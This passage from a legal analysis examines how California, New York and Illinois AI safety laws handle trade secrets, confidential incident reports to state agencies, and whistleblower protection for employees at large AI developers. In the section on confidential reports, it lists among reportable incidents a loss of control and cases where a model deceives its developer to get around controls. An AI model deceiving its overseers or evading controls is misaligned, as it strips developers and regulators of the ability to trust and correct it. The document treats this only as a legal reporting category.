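Hattingh's worry about future takings claims is also the reason to add a public-interest limit soon, before developers invest expecting to redact every trade secret.

The danger is real but probably smaller than Hattingh suggests. The legislature can permit redactions today without promising to permit them forever. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, and the legislature wrote in its opening findings that further legislation may be needed. A developer could hardly claim that a new rule came as a surprise. Hattingh himself notes that California has long required companies to disclose information they would rather hide, including the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware.

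The strongest takings claims would probably concern testing methods, because a company may use a method for years and apply it to many models. A state could reduce the risk of such claims by applying new rules only to future models, by offering benefits such as protection from some lawsuits in return for disclosure, or by providing a way to claim compensation.

*Monsanto* shows that a state would be in a much weaker legal position if it published information it had promised to keep confidential. The state laws include such promises for reports submitted privately.

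### Reports to the government in confidence

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The default schedule is every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours.

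The redaction clause does not cover these private reports, so a developer cannot leave out required information because it is a trade secret. But section 22757.13(f) exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the office may show the internal-use reports only to staff who need them.

The exemption for incident reports applies whether or not a report contains a trade secret, so proving that a report has no economic value would not help a journalist obtain it. The statute keeps these reports from the public more firmly than it protects a valuable testing method, even though incident records are weak candidates for trade secret protection.

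New York's similar exemption covers assessments of internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat the reference to section 1421 as a drafting error, since the act elsewhere requires a way to submit the summaries confidentially.

California may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets. New York's office can also pass reports on, and it "may consider" those risks but does not have to. If a report reached a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern requests for that copy, and the developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another federal exemption.

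The public will get only annual reports that combine and anonymize information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The reports must also leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. Because there are so few large developers, the states may struggle to describe an unusual incident in much detail without identifying the company. The EU's AI Office will usually know more than these states because it receives the test results, not just summaries of internal risk.

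### Employees who report a problem

An employee can sometimes lawfully disclose a trade secret even if the company objects. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation may give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is under seal.

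Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover the extra damages for willful misappropriation, or its legal fees, from the person it failed to notify.

The immunity does not cover giving documents to a newspaper, posting them online, or breaking into files that the person had no right to open. It also requires a suspected violation of law, and an alarming test result is not in itself a violation.

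SB 53 makes the federal immunity more useful to safety staff. A large developer must now follow its published framework, so skipping a promised test may break state law. Suppose an engineer finds a log showing that her company released a model without the cyber test its framework requires. She can send the log to California's attorney general in confidence, even if it contains details of a secret testing method. When frameworks were voluntary, she would have had more trouble identifying a law her employer had broken.

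State whistleblower laws can also protect her job. The Illinois bill bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation of the act to the authorities, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who saw the same log would have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

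California's protections have a similar gap. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The amended New York act has no section on whistleblowers. The federal immunity applies to any individual, including the salesperson, but it protects people only from liability under trade secret law, not from being fired.
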